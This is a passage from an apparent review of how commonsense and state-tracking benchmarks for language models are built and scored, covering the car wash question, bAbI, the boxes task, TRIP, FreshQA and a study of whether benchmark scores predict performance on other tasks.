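| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |
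| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 60.0% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 59.7% | 27.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

These scores are low partly because the requests, like HellaSwag's wrong endings, were kept because a model had failed on them. The results therefore don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They are also weak evidence of how models handle the car wash question in particular. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks third from last here and first on CORE-100. The tasks are quite different, since a CORE-100 question always has a workable option, while a SaliTrap request requires the model to object.

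The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. Another category covers responses in which the model mentions the problem only after it has started calculating. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates in the table leave less than 1% for this category, but another of the study's measures implies about 12%. The avoidance rate therefore probably includes some of these responses.

Models avoided the trap less often the more numbers a request contained. This fits the idea that numbers distract them, though requests with more numbers may be harder in other ways.

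Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. They retested four models on cases where the model had mentioned the problem but gone ahead anyway. When the new prompt pointed out the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, because they had already mentioned the problem once. The experiment excluded replies that never mentioned the problem, which were the most common kind of failure in ten of the twelve models.

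### Changing the prompt

The car wash question provides better evidence that at least one model had the knowledge. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 of Jo's trials. When asked in the next message how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases.

Jo then tried different instructions, again with 20 trials each. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. When the instructions included a description of the user that mentioned a Honda Civic parked in the driveway, the model got 30% right. It got 85% right when it had to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. In the 17 successful trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it wrote about getting the person there. With so few trials, the true rate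 for this last set of instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 100 out of 100 right. But when Jo put the same four steps inside the long prompt of a real interview-coaching product, the model got 0 out of 20 right with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. In one reply, the model recommended walking in the first line and only then worked out that the car had to be there.

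Li and colleagues found much smaller benefits on their paired questions. They tried three general instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, of about four points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it apply more requirements that weren't there.

### Objections to the question

Some people blame the question for not saying where the car is. A blog post called *The Car Wash Test* replies that listeners normally assume ordinary circumstances unless they hear otherwise, so the car is with its owner and in working order. The wording also suggests this, because if the car were already at the car wash, its owner couldn't drive it there and would have no reason to ask. The label still assumes a typical state, as COPA's labels do. Someone with two cars might have left the dirty one at the car wash that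 morning and could reasonably walk back to it.

If ambiguity were the main cause, stating the car's location should fix the problem. People who tried this online reported that several models then switched to driving. But in Jo's experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0% to 30%, and it helped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, even less. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) ran the question 210 times on Qwen3-8B under five sets of instructions, and the model recommended walking 194 times. When the instructions mentioned that the car was in the driveway, the model still chose walking in at least 85% of the sampled runs.

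A more serious objection is that people get it wrong too. For Wunderlich's study, the survey company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs. The sample is large enough to make the figure precise to about one point, but the respondents only had to press one of two buttons and had little reason to think carefully. Careless clicking probably doesn't explain all of the errors, because 57% of the respondents would have had to press a button at random if everyone else answered correctly. The question is evidently harder than it looks to someone who knows the answer, and a model that fails it now and then is not doing worse than the public, though one that fails every time is.

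In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Wunderlich's trial partly supports this. Grok 4.1 got 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 out of 10 without. But Sonar Reasoning Pro also got 0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

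Thinking hardly helped Qwen3-8B, which was wrong in 85% to 100% of sampled runs whether thinking was on or off. Jo at first seemed to find a benefit, but many of the replies had hit a length limit before reaching an answer, and the benefit disappeared in a rerun with a higher limit. Nine of the model's ten correct answers came with thinking on, so thinking may still help slightly.

### Newer models and a famous question

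In spring 2026 the blogger chorrocks retested systems from an earlier round, added new ones, and reported in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that most models still failed. The methods page, *The Carwash Test*, lists Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the systems tested by early May. The prompt was slightly different, since it mentioned a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away but didn't say that the owner wanted the car washed. Each result also comes from a single reply in a new chat, and Wunderlich's repeated runs showed that single replies are unreliable.

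A correct answer to this question is weaker evidence now than it was in February. The models in Wunderlich's trial must have finished training before the post appeared, so the five perfect scores can't come from having read about it. Later models may well have seen the question with its answer, which is a form of contamination. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist quoted in the IBM article, says the challenge no longer works because "It's been learned." That may be too sweeping, since most models still failed chorrocks's version, but it is a good reason not to test new models with the original question. Models that search the web can find the answer even more easily. In one of the replies to the question that Opper collects on a page, the model supports its choice by citing the models that passed the published test.

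New questions of the same kind avoid most of this problem. *BrainBench* has 100 of them, including one about whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. The best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3%, and GPT-4o got 39.7%. CORE-100, which dates from July, has the newest results on requirements like the one in the car wash question. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got all of its presence scenarios right, while GPT-5.4 got fewer than half. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

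## Tests that require tracking or looking up a state

In the car wash question, the car is always at home, so a model that always answers "drive" gets it right. A more direct test changes the situation and checks whether the model's answer changes. Researchers have done this with written stories, simulated homes, diagrams, and questions about the real world on a particular date.

### Footballs and photosynthesis

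*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that a program generates from a small simulated world. As in an old text adventure game, characters walk between rooms, pick things up, drop them and hand them to each other. The program records where everything is and writes a sentence for each action.

In one story, John is in the playground and picks up a football, and then Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is. No sentence gives its location, so a model has to infer it from where John is and what he is holding. If John then walked to the office, the answer to the same question would be different, and the program could look it up in its record.

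The story supplies all the facts, so the full text still determines the answer, as it does in COPA. But the same question comes up in many stories with different answers, so knowing where footballs usually are doesn't help. Each answer is a word or a short list, and is either right or wrong. One task also allows the answer "maybe", for example when John is in either the classroom or the playground and the question is whether he is in the classroom.

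bAbI's world is tiny. It has a vocabulary of about 150 words, and a typical task has four characters, six places and three objects. Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, wanted text written by people. Their dataset, ProPara, has 488 paragraphs in which crowd workers described processes such as photosynthesis and erosion. For each paragraph, annotators filled in a grid with the location of everything that the process creates, destroys or moves. This is part of a simplified example:

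| Step | Water | Carbon dioxide | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | soil | unknown | does not exist |
| Roots absorb water | roots | unknown | does not exist |
| The water flows to the leaf | leaf | unknown | does not exist |
| Light and carbon dioxide enter the leaf | leaf | leaf | does not exist |
| They combine with the water into a mixture | gone | gone | does not exist |
| The mixture forms sugar | gone | gone | leaf |

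The last step doesn't mention a place, but a reader knows that the sugar is in the leaf because its ingredients were there. *CLMSM* (2023) explains that a system gets one score for whether each thing was created, destroyed or moved, another for the step at which this happened, and a third for the location. Researchers also report the average of the three.

On ProPara, two of the best systems for bAbI barely beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built two new systems, one of which used a rule of inertia, under which a thing stays where it was unless the text indicates otherwise. The rule is a practical answer to the frame problem. Natural text also made the answers less certain. Five crowd workers filled in the locations for each paragraph, and the average agreement between pairs of workers was only 0.67.

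Checking the state after every step can show how a mistake arises. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) does this for ChatGPT and finds that, as a procedure gets longer, the model more often keeps an earlier mistake or changes a correct state that the step did not affect. Sometimes it switches from a wrong state back to the right one for no reason in the text, especially when the instructions are counterintuitive. Each state has only a few possible values, so some of these corrections must be luck. A test that checked only the final state would count them as successes.

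### Boxes whose contents change

When a text describes familiar things, a model can guess the answer. Eggs in a recipe often end up in a bowl, so a model that answers "the bowl" may not have followed the recipe. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) therefore returned to generated text. Its test has seven boxes, each with up to three objects from a list of 100 ordinary nouns. The text describes the starting contents, then lists up to 12 random operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box.

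Tang and colleagues, who used the same test for their study of models' internal activity, give an example with three operations:

| Operation | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | apple, peach, watch | clock |

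The other four boxes hold a television, a brain, a book and a pin throughout. The model has to complete the sentence "Box 1 contains the". Under Kim and Schuster's rules, it gets credit only if it names the apple, the peach and the watch, in any order, and nothing else.

A model could get the four unchanged boxes right by copying the first sentence, so an overall score can be misleading. Kim and Schuster found this problem in a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li and colleagues that involved colored liquids in beakers. A classifier used the language models' internal activity to identify the state of each beaker, and it was right for about 75% of them. But in 87.6% of cases the beaker either hadn't changed or had ended up empty, which is easy to predict. The classifier was right in 86.8% of those cases and in only 3.1% of the others.

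Kim and Schuster avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected a box. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated each box's starting contents. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested clearly beat a baseline that guessed from nearby objects, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

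The box task also misses one kind of error. No object appears in two boxes at once, so a model can treat a removed object as gone from the whole world and still answer correctly. Tang and colleagues wrote new questions to catch this. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and somebody removes the pill from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B left out the pill 56% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B left it out 27% of the time. When somebody removed an object and later put it into a different box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B only 1%.

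Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading. In their more natural stories, people's accuracy fell from 89% with one object in one place to 76% with three objects moving among three places. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 showed no such decline. Other models' results depended heavily on how the question was asked. Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions raised its accuracy by up to 52 points when it had to write down the location, but brought no such gain when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two locations. A model that writes a wrong answer may therefore have followed the story but failed to answer the question correctly.

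### Longer histories

Recent models still have trouble tracking many changes when all of them matter. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives a model a small artificial world and a list of events, and asks for the complete state afterward. With no events, all six models reproduced the starting state almost perfectly. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation before OpenAI's GPT-6 models, was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64.

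This scoring is strict because one wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different events were independent and the model never recovered from one, a score of 13% would mean it handled each event correctly about 97% of the time (0.969⁶⁴ ≈ 0.13). Llama's near-perfect scores on the short stories are consistent with this, because those stories have at most four objects and the question is about only one.

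A model can fail such a test because it can't work out the current state or because it can't use it. *When Context Changes* (2026) separates these causes by asking the same questions with either the full history of operations or a snapshot of the current state. Each operation in the history rearranges the result of the ones before.

| Model | Full history | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
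| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Nine of Claude's answers on the full histories hit a length limit, and it got 18 of the remaining 31 right. Both models used the state perfectly when they had it, so the difficulty was in working it out. The models had no tools, and they would probably have done much better if they could have run a short program to carry out the operations. An assistant that needs to check whether the heating is on should read the thermostat instead of going through a month of setting changes.

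### Stories that could not happen

*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduced TRIP, a benchmark that requires more than a final answer. Each question has two short stories that differ in one sentence, and one of the stories is physically impossible. In one pair, Ann sits down, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. She then writes in the book in one story and hears the telephone ring in the other.

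The model has to do three things:

1. Choose the story that could happen.
2. Find the two sentences in the other story that conflict, here the unplugging and the ringing.
3. Identify the physical states behind the conflict. The telephone has no power after the second sentence, but needs power in order to ring.

Crowd workers wrote the impossible versions by replacing one sentence of a normal story with one that was reasonable on its own but impossible given the rest. HellaSwag's wrong endings are often silly in any context, but a ringing telephone seems normal unless the reader remembers that Ann unplugged it. The dataset has 675 plausible and 1,472 implausible stories, and annotators labeled 20 physical attributes, such as whether a thing is wet, open or in pieces, before and after each sentence.

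The scoring has three tiers. Accuracy is the share of questions with the right story, consistency is the share with the right story and the right pair of sentences, and verifiability is the share with all of that and the right physical states. Each tier includes the one before, so

accuracy ≥ consistency ≥ verifiability

A model that chose stories by following what happens in them should get similar scores on all three measures. In 2021, RoBERTa chose the right story in 72.9% of the test questions, chose it and found the conflict in 19.1%, and also gave a fully correct account in 9.1%. Of the questions it answered correctly, it therefore failed to find the conflict in about three quarters and gave a fully correct account of only one in eight.

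Training also affected the result. RoBERTa reached up to 97% accuracy when the researchers trained it only to choose the right story. That score doesn't show that the model understood the stories, because a model trained this way doesn't identify any conflict, so nobody can check its reasons. In another experiment, the researchers trained RoBERTa on all three parts of the task and then left out the reward for choosing the right story. Its consistency on the validation questions rose from 6.8% to 22.4%, and its accuracy fell by less than two points. Rewarding the choice had apparently encouraged the model to make it without identifying the conflict.

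Gevers and Daelemans have since used TRIP to test whether scores on other benchmarks carry over. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) gives newer results for similar stories in Italian and Basque. In one story, George heats a glass of water in the microwave and the water gets cold. Here the model is given one story at a time and has to decide whether it is plausible.

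| Model | Stories | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | English | 49.5% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa | English | 72.9% | 19.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Italian | 87.6% | 65.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Basque | 84.8% | 47.7% | 26.8% |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | Basque | 81.5% | 48.1% | 30.5% |

Latxa is a version of Llama with extra training in Basque. The large models find the conflict far more often than RoBERTa did, but they still often choose correctly without identifying the states involved. The accuracy figures call for caution because two thirds of the Italian and Basque stories are implausible, so a model that called every story implausible would get 67%, about what Gemma 2 27B scored on the Italian ones (67.4%). The other two columns appear to count only the implausible stories, which makes the drop from accuracy to consistency harder to interpret.

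The last tier may also be too strict, because a model has to name the state in the annotators' terms. In the Italian and Basque versions, these terms include both "power" and "functional", and either seems a fair description of the problem with an unplugged telephone. A low verifiability score can mean that a model misunderstood the scene or that it chose a different word for the same problem.

Bourigault (2026), in *World Models in Words*, applies the same idea to diagrams of physical scenes, such as pulleys and collisions. An ordinary test asks a model to turn a picture and a question into an answer, a. Here, the model has to produce four things:

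(s₀, Δs, s₁, a)

Each model gives the starting state, the change, the resulting state and the answer, and a program checks whether they fit the scene and one another. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the seven models, answering 76% of the questions correctly, but 18% of those correct answers came with a description that failed the check. For the other models, the share was as high as 42%. The program sometimes disagreed with human judges, so part of the 18% may be its own mistakes. Bourigault acknowledges that the descriptions don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer. Still, a person who relied on the whole response would often get a false account of the scene along with a correct answer.

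### Is the house ready for the night?

In a written story, someone has already selected the facts worth mentioning. In a real home, the first task is to work out which facts matter. Dorbala, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Is the House Ready For Sleeptime?*, test this with S-EQA, a set of 2,000 yes-or-no questions about homes in a simulator called VirtualHome. The question in the title doesn't name any object. To answer it, a model has to realize that the lights and doors are relevant and then combine their states, roughly like this:

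ready = lights off AND doors locked AND windows closed

If any one of these is false, the answer should be no.

GPT-4 wrote the questions and predicted which object states each one depended on, and the researchers set up the simulator to match. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer became the label unless somebody thought the question had no answer. The researchers then asked GPT-4 the same questions and gave it the state of every object in the home. GPT-4's answers matched the labels only about half the time. The paper reports 46.2% agreement in one place and 46.8% disagreement in another.

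In one example, the television is on, the lights are off, and the question is whether the living room is ready for a movie night. GPT-4 answered no, saying the television might be distracting. Models that worked from pictures also had trouble. BLIP-2, the best of three, scored 42% on the original questions when given pictures of the room, and 58% on simple questions, such as whether the computer was on, when given pictures of individual objects.

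All these models are now old, and some of the questions are matters of taste. A more basic limit is that S-EQA pairs each question with a single arrangement of the home, so it doesn't check whether a model would change its answer if somebody left the front door open.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether a language model can simulate an environment. The model has to work out what an action does and report both the feedback and the resulting configuration. With reasoning switched on, seven leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the configuration right 99% to 100% of the time when the action left the state unchanged, but only 19% to 25% of the time when it changed something.

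The models' overall scores were between 39% and 43.5%, which implies that about three quarters of the actions changed something. If nine out of ten actions had changed nothing, the same models would have scored above 90%. The beaker experiment had the same problem. Any test of this kind should report separate scores for actions that change something and actions that don't.

### Questions with a date

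None of these tests requires knowledge of the real world as it is today, but other question sets do. Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi's SituatedQA (2021) collects questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, and attaches a date or a place to each. RealTime QA, which Jungo Kasai and colleagues started in 2022, takes new questions from weekly news quizzes and has systems answer them soon afterward. FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over years or within a year, and some rest on a false assumption.

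The three sets vary the state in different ways. SituatedQA changes the date in the question, so a model can sometimes answer from memory if the date is in the past. RealTime QA takes new questions from the news. FreshQA keeps the wording and updates the answer key, so its questions are the closest to being strictly state-dependent. In its strict grading mode, a response fails if any of its claims is false or out of date, even if the main answer is right.

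A model that can't search will do worse on such a set as time passes. If 30% of the answers change every year, a model that knew all of them when its training ended would score 70% after one year and about 49% after two. One of two models without search may therefore score higher only because it finished training later.

These tests only ask for the fact, but people usually want to know it in order to decide something. For example, the pharmacy on the corner might be closing early today. "When does the pharmacy close today?" tests whether a model can find this out. Suppose instead that Nadia finishes work at six, needs her prescription tonight, and asks whether to go to the pharmacy on the corner or the one at the station. The model now has to realize that closing times matter, look them up, and let the result change its advice. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

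P(good advice) = P(looks it up) × P(finds the right time) × P(uses it)

If each of these is 90%, Nadia gets good advice 73% of the time.

A model that succeeds at one of these steps may fail at another. In *When Context Changes*, both models answered every question correctly once they had the current state, but the questions were directly about that state. In Jo's car wash experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking even when the instructions mentioned the car in the driveway. FreshQA could not detect this kind of failure. S-EQA does require a judgment that depends on several facts, but the facts are about a simulated home and GPT-4 received all of them in advance.

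### Turning a COPA question into a pair

A small change to COPA's format would test whether a model uses the current state of the world. In the question with the premise "I knocked on my neighbor's door," neither option fits if the neighbor is away. The researcher would keep the first option, "My neighbor invited me in," and replace the second with "Nobody came to the door." The researcher would then ask the question twice, each time with a different entry in a calendar that the neighbor shares with the person at the door.

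| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Working from home, coffee with a friend at three | Flight to Lisbon yesterday, return on Friday |
| Premise and options | The same | The same |
| Label | My neighbor invited me in | Nobody came to the door |

The calendar should be separate from the question, among other documents that the model can open. If the premise mentioned the flight, the model would only have to read about it there, as with the forgotten gloves in *HellaSwag-Pro*.

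The model gets credit only if it answers correctly in both states. A model that guesses at random has a one-in-two chance in each state, so it gets both right 25% of the time. A model that ignores the calendar and always chooses the more typical result is right in only one state, so it never gets credit.

| Strategy | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 50% | 25% |
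| Always chooses the typical result | 50% | 0% |
| Uses the calendar in 60% of pairs, otherwise chooses the typical result | 80% | 60% |
| Always uses the calendar | 100% | 100% |

Scoring each question separately would make the first two strategies look the same. A score well below 25% on pairs would mean that the model was giving the same answer regardless of the state. A model that always recommends driving gets 50% under CORE-100's paired score, but it would get 0% if only complete pairs counted.

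Each option is right once and wrong once, as in Balanced COPA, so the words of the options alone don't reveal the label. The calendar still could if an entry read "nobody home", because a model could match it to the option containing "nobody". The example therefore mentions a flight and leaves the reader to infer the rest. A third calendar with an irrelevant change, such as an appointment for next month, would identify a model that switches its answer whenever anything is different.

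The researcher could also borrow TRIP's tiers by asking where the neighbor is and recording whether the model opened the calendar. A correct pair would count for more if the model also opened the calendar and answered that the neighbor was in Lisbon. Another version could leave the calendar empty and add the option "It depends on whether he is at home." Unlike the others, this version would test whether a model detects that a fact is missing.

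A researcher can apply the same method to the real world without waiting for the facts to change. When it is noon in Lisbon, it is evening in Tokyo, so a question about whether the nearest post office is open can have opposite answers at the same moment, depending only on the location setting on the user's phone.

### What these tests cost

Real-world labels go out of date, so a score means little without the date of the test. Saving the relevant web pages would let others repeat the test later, but the saved facts would no longer be current. Paired questions also need two labels, and people have to confirm both.

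A test of current facts mostly measures how recent a model's training data is, unless the model can search. If it can, the score also depends on whether the model searches, the query it uses, what the search engine returns and how well the model reads the results. The same model can therefore score differently with another search engine. The model may also find the answer key, which is already a risk for the car wash question.

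A simulated world avoids these problems because the program can produce as many new cases as needed, each with the right answer. But a model can learn patterns specific to the program's output. After fine-tuning on Kim and Schuster's box task, the small model T5 was almost perfect on new questions with the same phrasing. When the test questions used different objects and described the operations in different words, its accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed was only about 50%.

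The program's designers also decide in advance which objects and states can matter. In VirtualHome, an object is open or closed, on or off, present or absent. It has no popcorn or DVDs, so whether a living room is ready for a movie night depends on little more than the television and the lights.

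## Whether the scores predict performance on other tasks

Criterion validity is the extent to which a test's scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Scores that do this can be useful even if nobody is sure what they measure. If the models with the highest HellaSwag scores were also the best at following stories, taking hints and planning errands, someone choosing a model could rely on the score despite the benchmark's clumsy distractors and doubtful labels.

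Scores can still predict performance on other tasks when some of the questions are faulty. If a quarter of HellaSwag's labels were random, every model's score would move toward 25%, but with 10,000 questions the better models would still score higher. Surface cues make the scores less predictive if some models exploit them better than others.

Predicting performance on other tasks is also an easy standard to meet, because when models range from very weak to very strong, almost any test predicts almost any other to some degree. A commonsense benchmark should therefore improve on predictions made from a model's size and its scores on unrelated tests, a property researchers call incremental validity.

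### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

*Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, an early study by Kejriwal and Shen (2020), examined whether skill on one commonsense benchmark carries over to others. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based system on one of five benchmarks at a time and tested it on all five. The five included aNLI, which asks for the more likely explanation of two observations, and CycIC, which covers general knowledge and simple logic.

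| Trained on | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | aNLI | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 68.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQa | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 68.8% | 50.8% |
| aNLI | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 81.9% | 44.2% |
| CycIC | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 62.8% | 81.1% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 20% |

The system always scored highest on a benchmark when it had trained on that benchmark. Kejriwal and Shen measured the drop from other training as a share of that best score. Training on HellaSwag instead lowered the score by 7.5% on PIQA and 33% on Social IQa. This measure makes transfer to PIQA look better than it was, because guessing gets half of PIQA right. Counting only points above chance, the HellaSwag-trained system earned 78% of the best score on PIQA and 42% on Social IQa.

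Some of what the system learned in fine-tuning clearly carried over, but much of it was specific to each benchmark. The study is mainly of historical interest now that evaluators rarely fine-tune. It also used a single system, so it can't show whether the models that rank highest on HellaSwag rank highest on other tasks.

### Twenty-three models and eight outside tasks

Testing whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks requires many models. Gevers and Daelemans published a study in August 2026 that used 23, all with downloadable weights and between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They belong to six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. Each model answered HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Social IQa, along with a repaired version of each (GoldenSwag, WinoWhat, a reworded PIQA and a filtered Social IQa). It then attempted eight other tasks that depend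 on unstated everyday knowledge.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character believes, which may be wrong | 192 |
| TRIP | Whether events in a story are physically possible | about 100 |
| TimeDial | A missing expression of time in a conversation | 60 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies without saying it | 121 |
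| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 |
| SARC7 | Which of seven kinds of sarcasm a remark is | about 100 |

Gevers and Daelemans used three control tests as proxies for general ability: grammar questions from BLiMP, questions on algebra, logic and college mathematics from MMLU-Redux, and the graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. They scored everything by averaged log-likelihood so that differences in format wouldn't affect the comparison.

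### Comparing the rankings

Their basic measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's rank on the benchmark and its rank on the task, and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on HellaSwag and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another task. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of the squared differences, Σd², is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

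The average correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks was 0.34 for HellaSwag and WinoGrande, 0.38 for PIQA and 0.28 for Social IQa. A model's rank on HellaSwag differed from its rank on a task by 5.9 places on average. If the rankings of the 23 models were unrelated, the average difference would be about 7.7 places, so HellaSwag predicted task rankings a little better than chance.

HellaSwag was almost no help in finding the best models for other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on each benchmark with the top three on each of eight outside tasks. They divided the number of models on both lists by the number on at least one. HellaSwag averaged 0.10, which means the lists shared one model on four tasks and none on the other four. Two random lists would average 0.08. WinoGrande had the highest average, at 0.25. The outside tasks are small enough for luck to affect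 their top three, but someone choosing a model faces the same problem.

These averages combine very different results. Eight benchmarks and eight tasks give 64 correlations, and about three would be significant at the usual 5% level even if none were real. The researchers therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. The positive correlations that remained significant were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP. SARC7 also correlated with the benchmarks when the researchers used accuracy, but less consistently when they used macro-F1, a measure that gives each answer category equal weight. On Implicature, some of the macro-F1 correlations were significantly negative.

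### Taking out size and general ability

A large, well-trained model tends to do well on everything, which could produce these correlations even if common sense played no part. Gevers and Daelemans therefore calculated how each model should rank on a benchmark and on a task given its size, family and control scores. They then correlated the differences between the actual and expected ranks, to test whether a model that ranks higher than expected on HellaSwag, for example, also ranks higher than expected on TRIP.

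None of these correlations was significant after the correction for multiple tests, though some were still large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP. The test is weak because it includes only 23 models and adjusts for many variables. If the family counts as five variables and each control test as one, the correlation left after adjustment has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, even before the correction. The benchmarks may still add something that this method couldn't detect.

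Another test asked how well the scores predict results for an unfamiliar kind of model. The researchers left out one family, such as Gemma, and fitted a regression to the other five. They used it to predict how each Gemma model would do on a task, then repeated this for every family. Let y be a model's actual result, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average result. The measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

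Perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number. The table compares predictions from size and the control tests alone with the best predictions that also used commonsense scores. The first column is derived from the gains that the study reports.

| Task and measure | Size and controls | With commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs, accuracy | −0.283 | 0.483 |
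| False Beliefs, macro-F1 | −0.424 | 0.271 |
| TRIP, accuracy | 0.040 | 0.451 |
| TRIP, macro-F1 | 0.007 | 0.397 |

An R² of 0.451 means that the typical error was about 26% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average. The predictions are therefore useful but far from precise. The figure also slightly overstates their accuracy, because it is the best result from three regressions, one using the original benchmarks, one using the repaired ones and one using both. All three used averages over four benchmarks, so HellaSwag scores alone might predict less accurately.

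The scores predicted performance on the other tasks less well. For Presupposition, R² was 0.242 for accuracy and 0.077 for macro-F1. Implicature and Indirect Requests were predictable only by macro-F1, and TimeDial only by accuracy. For CEI and SARC7, every version of the regression did worse than predicting the average.

### What the TRIP result is worth

TRIP's stories depend on physical states, such as whether Ann has unplugged the telephone. The link between TRIP and the benchmarks is therefore the closest evidence that scores on tests like HellaSwag correlate with the ability to track such states.

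However, the study scored only the models' final answers. It left out TRIP's stricter tiers, which had shown that RoBERTa often chose the right story without finding the conflict. A correlation with TRIP accuracy could therefore come from models that choose the right story without tracking what happens in it.

Format may partly explain why benchmark scores predict performance on some tasks better than others. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are predictable because the model picks the text that best fits a situation, as it does in the benchmarks. CEI, SARC7, Implicature and Presupposition reuse the same few labels, and the researchers had to correct for a model's general preference for some labels. Format can't be the full explanation, because TimeDial and Indirect Requests didn't need this correction and were still hard to predict.

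General ability is the most serious alternative explanation. The control tests cover grammar, mathematics and advanced science, and many of the smaller models were probably close to guessing on the mathematics and science. If the controls measure general ability poorly, adding a HellaSwag score can improve the prediction just because it measures general ability better. A model that handles ordinary English prose well would tend to score high on both HellaSwag and TRIP.

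Other results fit this explanation. The four original benchmarks are supposed to cover different things, from pronouns to social life, but their rankings of the 23 models typically correlated at about 0.92 with one another. Across all pairs, benchmarks also correlated more weakly with tasks in their own area than with tasks in other areas. Physical tasks came closest to the expected pattern of stronger correlations within an area. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a similar problem in a large collection of leaderboard results, where standard statistical methods for finding the abilities behind test scores often found a proxy for model size instead.

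The small task sets make these results less certain. A score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 questions and 8.2 points on CEI's 31. This noise weakens correlations, so the benchmarks might predict CEI better than they appear to. But they predicted Presupposition only modestly, even though it has 201 questions.

The study also included no frontier models. Its newest models date from 2024, and none could reason in writing before answering, because log-likelihood scoring does not allow it. HellaSwag would probably predict less among today's leading models, since their scores are too close together to give a meaningful ranking. None of the eight tasks depended on current facts about the world, so the study provides no evidence about whether a high-scoring model would check that a shop was open.

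### Repaired benchmarks

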